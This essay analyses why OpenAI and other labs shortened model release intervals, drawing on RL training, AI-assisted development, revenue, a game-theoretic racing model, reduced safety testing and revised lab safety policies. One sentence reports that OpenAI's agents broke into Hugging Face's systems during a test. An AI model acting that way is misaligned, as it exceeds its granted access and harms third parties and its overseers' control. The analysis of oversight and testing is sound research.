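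Both companies began building their models before that week. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's capabilities and risks, has the same date as the launch and includes OpenAI's risk classifications, so OpenAI must have assessed the model beforehand. It treated the model as highly capable in biology, for example, but not in AI self-improvement. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying that its team had used early versions to debug the model's own training. Anthropic's launch material compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2 because OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-5.3-Codex.

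OpenAI also launched before it was ready to give every customer access. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reports that paying ChatGPT users could use GPT-5.3-Codex immediately, but OpenAI delayed full API access because of the model's hacking abilities. Developers had to wait another 19 days. An earlier announcement therefore does not always mean an earlier full release.

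Moving one launch date barely affects a lab's average pace, because an earlier launch shortens the interval before it and lengthens the next by the same amount. GPT-5.3-Codex came 49 days after the previous model in OpenAI's coding series and 28 days before the next one, a mean of 38.5 days. If OpenAI had launched it a week later, on 12 February, the intervals would have been 56 and 21 days, with the same mean. To bring the average down, a lab has to keep finishing models sooner.

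### Reactions to DeepSeek and Google

DeepSeek released R1, a general reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A week later its app was the most popular free app in Apple's store, and the model's low cost had shaken stock markets. OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive in a post on X, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and added, "we will pull up some releases" (The Hill, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*). Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* took this to mean OpenAI would fast-track releases, which is the natural reading.

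Altman didn't say which releases he meant. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that o3 was one of them, but OpenAI had already announced that model in December. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini within four days of Altman's post, so it must have been nearly finished before he wrote the post, and DeepSeek at most brought forward its launch.

OpenAI next reacted mainly to Google. In the first week of December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, which leaked to The Information and the *Wall Street Journal*. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro two weeks earlier, and Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* says it was topping leaderboards at the time. In the memo, Altman called this "a critical time for ChatGPT" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*) and said OpenAI would delay other plans, including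 advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

Before that launch, Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said publicly that the code red was partly about pushing "the rate at which we see improvement" in the models, and he promised a series of releases "starting fairly soon". This is closer to a statement about pace than anything Simo reportedly said about Anthropic. Nolan mentions Anthropic as a second source of pressure, particularly among business customers and software engineers, but the memo focused on ChatGPT, where Google was the greater threat.

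The memo suggests that Google mattered more than Anthropic to OpenAI's acceleration that December, though release dates can't confirm this. Brockman's interview gives some reason to think Anthropic mattered more, because that winter's models presumably benefited from coding work OpenAI began in mid-2025, before Gemini 3 existed. Anthropic may have influenced what OpenAI was building, and Google when OpenAI launched it.

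### Whether releases sped up afterwards

If these statements marked real changes of pace, OpenAI's releases should have come closer together after each one. The table shows the three intervals between flagship releases that ended before each statement and the three that ended after it.

| OpenAI's statement | Main rival | Three intervals before | Mean | Three intervals after | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
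| Altman's post, January 2025 | DeepSeek | 189, 122, 84 | 132 days | 84, 48, 113 | 82 days |
| The code red, December 2025 | Google | 48, 113, 97 | 86 days | 29, 56, 28 | 38 days |
| Simo's meeting, March 2026 | Anthropic | 29, 56, 28 | 38 days | 49, 77, 56 | 61 days |

OpenAI's releases sped up most after the code red. They were also closer together after the DeepSeek post, but OpenAI had made most of that change before R1 came out, by which point the interval between releases was down to 84 days. OpenAI's releases slowed down after the meeting about Anthropic.

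OpenAI was already releasing coding models about once a month before the meeting, so the meeting can't have started that faster pace. From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 to GPT-5.4 in early March 2026, releases in the coding series came an average of 35 days apart. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026, the average was 64 days. Including the two cheaper Sol models released in September would lower the second average to 43 days, still longer than before the meeting.

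OpenAI's safety problems in the summer of 2026 can explain only part of the slowdown. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, the company slowed some research and paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came out before that incident, at intervals of 49 and 77 days, so the slowdown had already started.

OpenAI's coding strategy also predates the news of the meeting. Fortune (2026) reported on 4 March that Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex, wanted to bring coding agents to people who don't write software. According to Quartz, Codex already had more than two million weekly users by the time of the meeting, about four times as many as in January, so Simo was giving more resources to a product that was growing quickly.

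The meeting may be the wrong starting point, since Brockman dates OpenAI's serious effort to mid-2025. Between then and March 2026, the time between releases in OpenAI's coding series fell from about four months to one. This makes it plausible that competition with Anthropic's Claude Code pushed OpenAI to speed up, but we would expect the same pattern if OpenAI was quickly improving its first coding agent, which it had just launched, or if it sped up in December because of Google.

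### How far to trust the statements

Executives can name a rival for reasons that have little to do with release dates. Simo was preparing staff for cuts, which are easier to accept when there is an outside threat. Lightcap called the code red "a way of forcing company focus" and said many businesses do the same. Altman posted about DeepSeek while investors were wondering whether American labs had lost their advantage, so he had good reason to promise better models soon. Musk had to explain why he was rebuilding a company he had founded only three years earlier.

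In leaked meetings, executives may be more candid than they are with customers, since no company likes to advertise a competitor's product. But the leaker chooses what to pass on, and journalists choose the most quotable parts. A dispute with a named rival also makes a better story than a budget decision, so the coverage probably overstates how much of the change was about Anthropic.

Most of the statements concern priorities, which a company can change without releasing anything sooner. Suppose training a coding model takes 100 units of computing power, and a lab uses 2 units a day, finishing in 50 days. The lab then closes a video product, which lets it use 2.5 units a day. It could shorten the release interval by training the same model in 40 days. It could also leave the interval unchanged and use the extra capacity to serve existing customers, or to train a model with 25% more computing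 power over the same 50 days.

OpenAI seems to have closed Sora to free up computing power, which The Decoder reports it wanted for both training and running other models. Brockman told Kantrowitz that high demand for every model had made computing power scarce, and that OpenAI didn't have enough even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for its users. He also said that Sora belonged to a different branch of research from the GPT models. A company this short of computing power would have reason to drop a video product even without a rival in coding.

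Better evidence would be an internal schedule showing a rival's planned launch date before and after a Claude release, and the reason for the change. None of the leaks described in these reports includes one.

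## Causes of shorter intervals other than rivalry with Anthropic

Without internal schedules, we can judge how much rivalry with Anthropic mattered only by estimating how much other causes could have shortened release intervals. New training methods could explain all of the first fall in OpenAI's intervals, in 2025, but not the second, which began that December. The possible causes of the second fall, including rivalry, occurred too close together for us to separate their effects.

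### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Labs improve these models largely through reinforcement learning, which suits code because software tests can check the answers. A lab can test and release a model after one round of this training, then continue training it on harder problems. Each round can produce a better model without months of new pre-training.

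If this method shortened release intervals, labs should have released models faster from late 2024 whether or not they were trying to catch up with Claude. Capability should also have risen fastest on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The best evidence on capability is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which looks for a change of pace in four measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Evidence of faster progress |
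|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index | Many benchmarks combined | Strong |
| Time horizon, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR | Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | Strong |
| Combined maths index | Several maths benchmarks | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 | Coding problems with five attempts and no outside tools | None |

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and tested how well each predicted later scores, mainly over the next six months. On the three measures that sped up, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several gradually bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study provides stronger evidence for an acceleration than for its exact rate.

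WeirdML V2 may be the exception because labs haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. But the benchmark also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. Epoch AI adds that in the same few months, labs began using more computing power to answer each question, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

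The study measures capability, which can be related to release intervals by assuming that a lab releases a flagship each time it gains 3 points on Epoch AI's index. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, which would mean a flagship every 183 days. Since reasoning models arrived, the rate has been 14 points a year, which would shorten the interval by 57%, to 78 days. OpenAI's mean flagship interval fell by 44% between 2024 and 2025, so faster progress would be enough to explain that fall.

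The same calculation does not explain why OpenAI had begun to speed up before September 2024, or why releases came faster in December 2025. The index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, so a lab that waited for the same gain each time would have had no reason to speed up in December 2025.

Some labs had reinforcement learning and didn't speed up. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, but its mean interval between releases grew longer that year. Meta went 368 days without releasing a flagship model. Reinforcement learning makes frequent releases possible, but a lab still has to choose to make them and have something worth releasing.

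The effect may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A lab that raises that share from 1% to 10% gets ten times as much reinforcement learning from the same budget, but a lab already at 50% can at most double it. OpenAI did release models less often from the spring of 2026, although Epoch AI's index stayed on trend until at least June.

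### Smaller steps between models

A lab can also release more often by putting less progress into each model. If capability rises at a steady 14 points a year, five releases gain an average of 2.8 points each, and ten gain 1.4. Customers end the year with an equally good model in both cases.

The scores in Epoch AI's September table can be used to check whether this happened. The table below covers two consecutive periods for each lab and counts the main releases in each, excluding the first model named and including the second.

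| Period | Releases | Mean interval | Gain per release | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1-preview to GPT-5 | 4 | 82 days | 3.6 points | 16 points |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 56 days | 1.8 points | 12 points |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 4 | 68 days | 2.0 points | 11 points |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 | 5 | 39 days | 2.5 points | 23 points |

OpenAI's release interval fell by almost a third while its gain per release fell by half, so on this index it was releasing models more often without improving them any faster. The size of the fall in gain depends on the starting point, because o1-preview was an early version of a new kind of model. Starting from the finished o1 gives an earlier gain of 2.4 points per release and a fall of about a quarter. The gains are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval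 for GPT-5.6 Sol's score is 5.7 points wide.

Anthropic's releases came closer together, but the improvement per release did not shrink. Its gain of 23 points a year overstates the pace, because the period ends with Fable 5, the first in a new top line of models. No Claude model had scored higher by the start of September, and extending the period to then gives 16 points a year, which is still faster than before.

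OpenAI shortened its intervals by making each release a smaller step, but this doesn't show why it did so. It may have wanted to keep up with Claude, respond to Google, or sell improvements sooner, or it may have released more often because each round of reinforcement learning produced a usable model.

Frequent releases can also make steady progress look like an acceleration. Suppose the best model inside a lab improves by a constant 14 points a year. If the lab releases one model a year, its public model trails its internal one by 7 points on average. With monthly releases, the average gap is about 0.6 points. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore narrows the average gap by more than 6 points, and a chart that holds the score flat between releases will show this catch-up as a burst of progress.

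Epoch AI avoids this in one version of its study by interpolating a score for every day along a straight line from each record-setting model to the next, which gives 14 points a year under either schedule. It also ran the analysis on record-setting models alone, on numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with scores held flat between releases. Its main conclusions were the same each time, so the acceleration after reasoning models appeared isn't a side effect of more frequent releases.

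### AI-assisted development

Business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) argued in June that if AI can improve itself, even in a very limited way, labs should release products, harnesses and models more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other lab. SwiftAlerts counted releases to test his claim and found the pattern he described. It warned that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern.

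The pattern lasted only a few more weeks. At the end of June, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *The Twilight of the Chatbots* that Google hadn't released a new model for a while. Google and xAI then each released three main models between July and September. Engineers at both companies also had AI help, so AI assistance could have sped up all four labs, but then the difference between the labs would no longer be evidence of that effect. The Chinese lab MiniMax also described such a loop, saying its M2.7 model helped build itself, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic confronts the RSI clock*.

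OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) gives the most detailed account of AI helping with a particular coding release, and calls the model "instrumental in creating itself". The team used Codex to debug the training run, adapt the harness and trace bugs that affected users. A data scientist built new data pipelines with the model to make sense of odd test results, and Codex helped summarise thousands of data points in under three minutes.

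Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines that "Codex built itself" an overstatement, since other software companies already used AI for similar work. OpenAI also credited the recent improvements to research projects lasting months or years. The intervals between OpenAI's releases grew from 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex to 49 and then 77, but they should have kept shrinking as the models improved if AI help were the main cause of OpenAI's pace.

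#### From more code to faster releases

Anthropic reported that by the second quarter of 2026, its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if each line of code was as good and as concise as before. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that some colleagues disagree.

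Even if Kwa is right, a release might not come twice as soon. Suppose a point release takes 60 days, 20 of which are spent writing code. If coding becomes eight times faster, those 20 days shrink to 2.5 and the release takes 42.5 days, 29% less than before. Work that AI hasn't sped up accounts for 40 of those days. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

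Research also needs computing power, which faster coding doesn't supply. Todd estimated in the spring that if AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. If each release still brought the same gain, release intervals would be about 17% shorter.

#### Anthropic's changing estimate

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI doing research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

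For most of 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached that threshold, and in July it judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's September assessment, published with Opus 5.5, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

METR began an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data in August and published its findings in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup.

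Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on what Anthropic expects from future models rather than what it has seen from current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

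If AI supplies 80% of a 1.9-fold speedup, its help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If each release brought the same gain as before, intervals would then be 42% shorter. That would more than account for the 35% fall in the mean interval between Opus versions from 2025 to 2026, but not for the 60% fall across all of Anthropic's main releases.

The timing weakens this explanation. Anthropic's intervals had been shortening since early 2025, months before the acceleration METR measured began. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when OpenAI's pace changed. Rodriguez writes that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration at Anthropic but can't explain why it has lasted.

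A lab can speed up its research without shortening its release intervals, because it doesn't always release its improved models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, all better than the models it was selling. thezvi notes that, based on public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in pace otherwise.

There are good reasons to doubt the precise figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's further caveats that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

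Staff estimates are harder still to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said it made them 12 times as productive on average. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in November but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

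The evidence described here includes no comparable outside study of OpenAI, Google or xAI. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in January 2026 that the available evidence wasn't good enough to measure how far AI had automated AI research. It found that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, which is still true for the labs that supposedly reacted to Claude.

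### Money, computing power and parallel teams

With more money, a lab can hire several teams and stagger their work. If each model takes 120 days from start to finish, three teams that start 40 days apart can release one every 40 days without spending less time on each. Anthropic's three model lines fit this pattern, since it has replaced its Sonnet model about every four months since 2024 while the interval between releases across all three lines has become much shorter.

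Having more customers and partners also gives developers reasons to release extra models. A week after GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI released a smaller, very fast version of it through a partnership with the chipmaker Cerebras (*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*). The main series leaves out small models like this one, but broader counts may include it.

Revenue grew fast enough to pay for more teams. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year.

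The need to earn back training costs also gives labs a reason to release models quickly. A commentator quoted by Willison (2026) argues that labs recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. The median lead on Epoch AI's index is 48 days, so a one-week delay could shorten a model's time in the lead by about 15%. This pressure comes from whichever rival is next, so it would exist without Anthropic as long as other labs were close behind.

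Funding doesn't explain which labs sped up. Meta could afford to train frontier models throughout 2025 but went a year without releasing one. Computing power was also hard to buy at times. Todd found that rental prices for AI chips, which usually fall by about 30% a year, rose by 30% over four months in early 2026.

Frequent releases don't depend on a steady supply of new base models, at least in the short run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Any effect of the delay on releases will come later.

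### Whether Claude lies behind these causes

Some of these causes may themselves be results of Anthropic's influence. If Claude's success persuaded investors to put money into coding, and OpenAI used the money to hire another team, then the money is one of the steps by which Claude sped up OpenAI. Attributing the whole effect to money would leave out Claude's part in it.

Reasoning models are the cause most likely to be independent of the rivalry with Anthropic, since OpenAI had very probably begun work on them before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. Claude's lead was in code, but Epoch AI found that progress in maths accelerated too, which we would expect from a better training method but not from a contest over coding alone.

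Claude may still have influenced what rivals used the method for, and may have contributed to OpenAI's push on ordinary software engineering from mid-2025. Without Claude, OpenAI might have put more of that effort into maths or science while releasing models just as often.

The effect of revenue on release intervals is harder to separate from Anthropic's. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's at 10 times, so the acceleration in total revenue comes mainly from Anthropic. That money can't have funded a second team at OpenAI, but if Anthropic hadn't existed, OpenAI might have earned some of it and had more to spend on training.

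Claude Code's sales may also have shown other companies how much coding agents could earn. This is plausible for xAI, which launched its first coding agent only in May 2026. It is less plausible for OpenAI, which had supplied the model behind GitHub Copilot since 2021 and knew that programmers would pay. Investors' records, unlike the published figures, could show how much Claude's revenue influenced the funding of its rivals.

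Anthropic can also speed up competitors' AI-assisted development by selling them Claude, even without any rivalry. A competitor's engineer who uses Claude Code to fix a training program may finish sooner, and labs that train on Claude's outputs may save time on data.

### What the data cannot separate

The causes overlap most around December 2025, when OpenAI sped up just after strong releases from both Google and Anthropic. By then its push on software engineering was about half a year old, its engineers had increasingly useful coding agents, and its coding revenue was growing quickly. Any of these could have shortened the intervals, alone or in combination. With data from one lab, covering one change of pace and the seven intervals after it, statistical analysis can't separate their effects.

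A lab might release smaller improvements for any of these reasons, so smaller improvements don't show whether rivalry with Anthropic shortened the intervals. Comparing labs doesn't help much either, because they all had access to reinforcement learning and coding agents and all competed with Claude.

OpenAI's internal records of when it started and finished training each model would help identify the cause of the shorter intervals. If training took less time, better training methods or AI assistance would be more likely causes. If training took as long but release followed sooner, commercial pressure or a rival's launch would be more likely. Labs do much of their safety testing between the end of training and release, so the same dates would also show whether OpenAI had less time for it.

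## Whether faster release came at the cost of caution

There is some evidence that OpenAI cut its safety testing as it released models faster, but it concerns general models, and the competitors mentioned are mainly Google, Meta and xAI rather than Anthropic. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written policies that let them do less for safety if rivals do less, though both accepted some delays for safety reasons in 2026.

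### A model of racing

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could make developers less careful. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

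The larger µ is, the more capability decides the race and the less a team gains by skimping on safety. The model also includes enmity, *e*, which is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Take the case where no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. At equilibrium the two effects balance:

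*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second most capable.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader sets its safety at 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which makes winning worth less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would cut its safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would double to 80%.

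Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall probability of disaster.

| What teams know | When µ is small | When µ is large | µ is large from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(*en*) | 0 | *en* |
| Their own | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) | *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) | *e* |

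With enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these results for two teams and for five.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

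AI labs publish benchmark scores and can try each other's models, so they are closest to the case where every competitor knows the others' capabilities. In that case, Anthropic would increase the risk both by joining the race and by staying close to its rivals. But a large lead for Claude would reduce the risk, because Anthropic could be more careful and still stay ahead. The model therefore supports the worry that Anthropic joined the race more than the worry that Claude pulled ahead in it.

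That result depends on there being a single winner, but several labs sell coding models at once, and a model in second place can still do harm. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race over many rounds, which is closer to this market. In its model, teams that skip precautions move faster, and teams share the benefits in proportion to their speed. A disaster becomes more likely each time the winner skips precautions.

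In a race like that, a lab that has fallen behind may be more dangerous than the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This is the best support in this research for the idea that Claude's lead made its rivals less careful, although players in a simple game, unlike labs, don't have a reputation, lawyers or customers to consider.

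Researchers also disagree about the effects of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

None of these models lets us infer a lab's safety level from its release dates. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, so a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 and a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2 both score 0.3. The second team is twice as likely to cause a disaster. Release dates are at best a rough guide to the score, so a lab that starts releasing faster may have become more capable, less careful or both. To tell which, we need evidence about its testing.

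### Less time for testing

The best-known evidence comes from a *Financial Times* report of April 2025. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months and the reasoning model o3 for days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that a current tester called the change "reckless".

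All of these articles summarise the same *Financial Times* report, so they count as one source, though its eight sources are much better evidence than a single leak. The Decoder writes that, according to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, and City AM lists the same three companies. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* also mentions DeepSeek as background. None of the articles mentions Anthropic, even though it had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code less than two months earlier.

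OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's new safety framework, published four days after the *Financial Times* story.

Automation is a reasonable answer to the complaint that testers had only days, since a program can run thousands of test questions overnight. It doesn't answer the newspaper's other criticisms. One was that OpenAI had promised to test specially trained versions of its models for dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, but had done so only for older, weaker models. In its safety report for o3-mini, for example, OpenAI gave such a result only for GPT-4o. Another criticism was that testers sometimes received an earlier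 version of a model than customers did. OpenAI said the two versions were nearly identical.

The o3 case also shows that the release interval is weak evidence of how much testing a model received. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, so it had months in which to give testers more time. The testers may have had only days because OpenAI finished the final version late.

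More than a year later, some outside testers described the same problem in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). They said they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often had to share one capped connection to the model, so they couldn't run large tests in the time they had.

Axios doesn't name the labs that cut testing time or single out coding models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thought testing periods were short because companies give outside testers access voluntarily, so the testers have to "stay on their good side". If he is right, a lab could cut outsiders' time whether or not it was in a hurry.

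Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, since a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, the time between the end of training and release is becoming a worse measure of caution. A lab could shorten that time and still be safer overall by testing earlier.

#### Late and missing safety documents

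Labs usually publish a system card, also called a model card, with each major model. In 2025 three labs released important models without one at launch. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March, calling it experimental, and published its model card in April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and published no system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

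The day after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI decides whether a model such as GPT-4.1 counts as frontier, so the commitment is weak when many releases are incremental.

A late document is consistent with racing, since a lab that puts safety first could have delayed the release until the document was ready. But it doesn't show that the lab skipped tests, because writing up results takes time even after testing is complete. A lab that publishes on time may also have tested very little.

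### What the labs' policies say about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that advances in reasoning let the company release better models "more often than ever" without as much training, so its tests must work faster. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. OpenAI conducts slower "deep dives", such as work with human experts or laboratory studies, when its safety advisers ask for more evidence.

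Smaller updates can also get less testing. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but its examples include incremental updates only when they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. A lab that ships more point releases will therefore do less testing per release on average, even if it never cuts a test to beat a rival. It may not do less testing overall, since three releases tested for 10 days each get as much testing in total as one release tested for 30 days.

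OpenAI also dropped one kind of test. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that it handles the risk through other policies.

The clause about rivals lets OpenAI lower its own requirements only if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

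A rival can't trigger this clause just by having a better coding model or releasing one sooner. Anthropic is also unlikely to trigger it, because the company already had extra protections for models that could help someone make biological weapons. The clause is about safeguards, though, so OpenAI could shorten its testing without using it.

#### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep its models' risks acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces that with promises that depend on competitors. The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

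| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

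The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, although it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). The July version of the policy still included the section on competitors.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. The two-team example above shows how that could happen. Suppose the leader raises its safety from 0.6 to 0.8 on its own. The second team can now win by cutting its safety to just under 0.5, which it prefers to letting the leader win. The chance of disaster then rises from 40% to about 50%.

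Anthropic's first promise also closely resembles the model's formula, *s* = Δ/*e*, since in both the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. This means Anthropic now plans to act much as Armstrong and colleagues expect a racing team to act, though that doesn't make the policy wrong.

Critics and supporters mostly agree on what changed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads the new policy as allowing Anthropic to release a potentially unsafe model if someone else released one first. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

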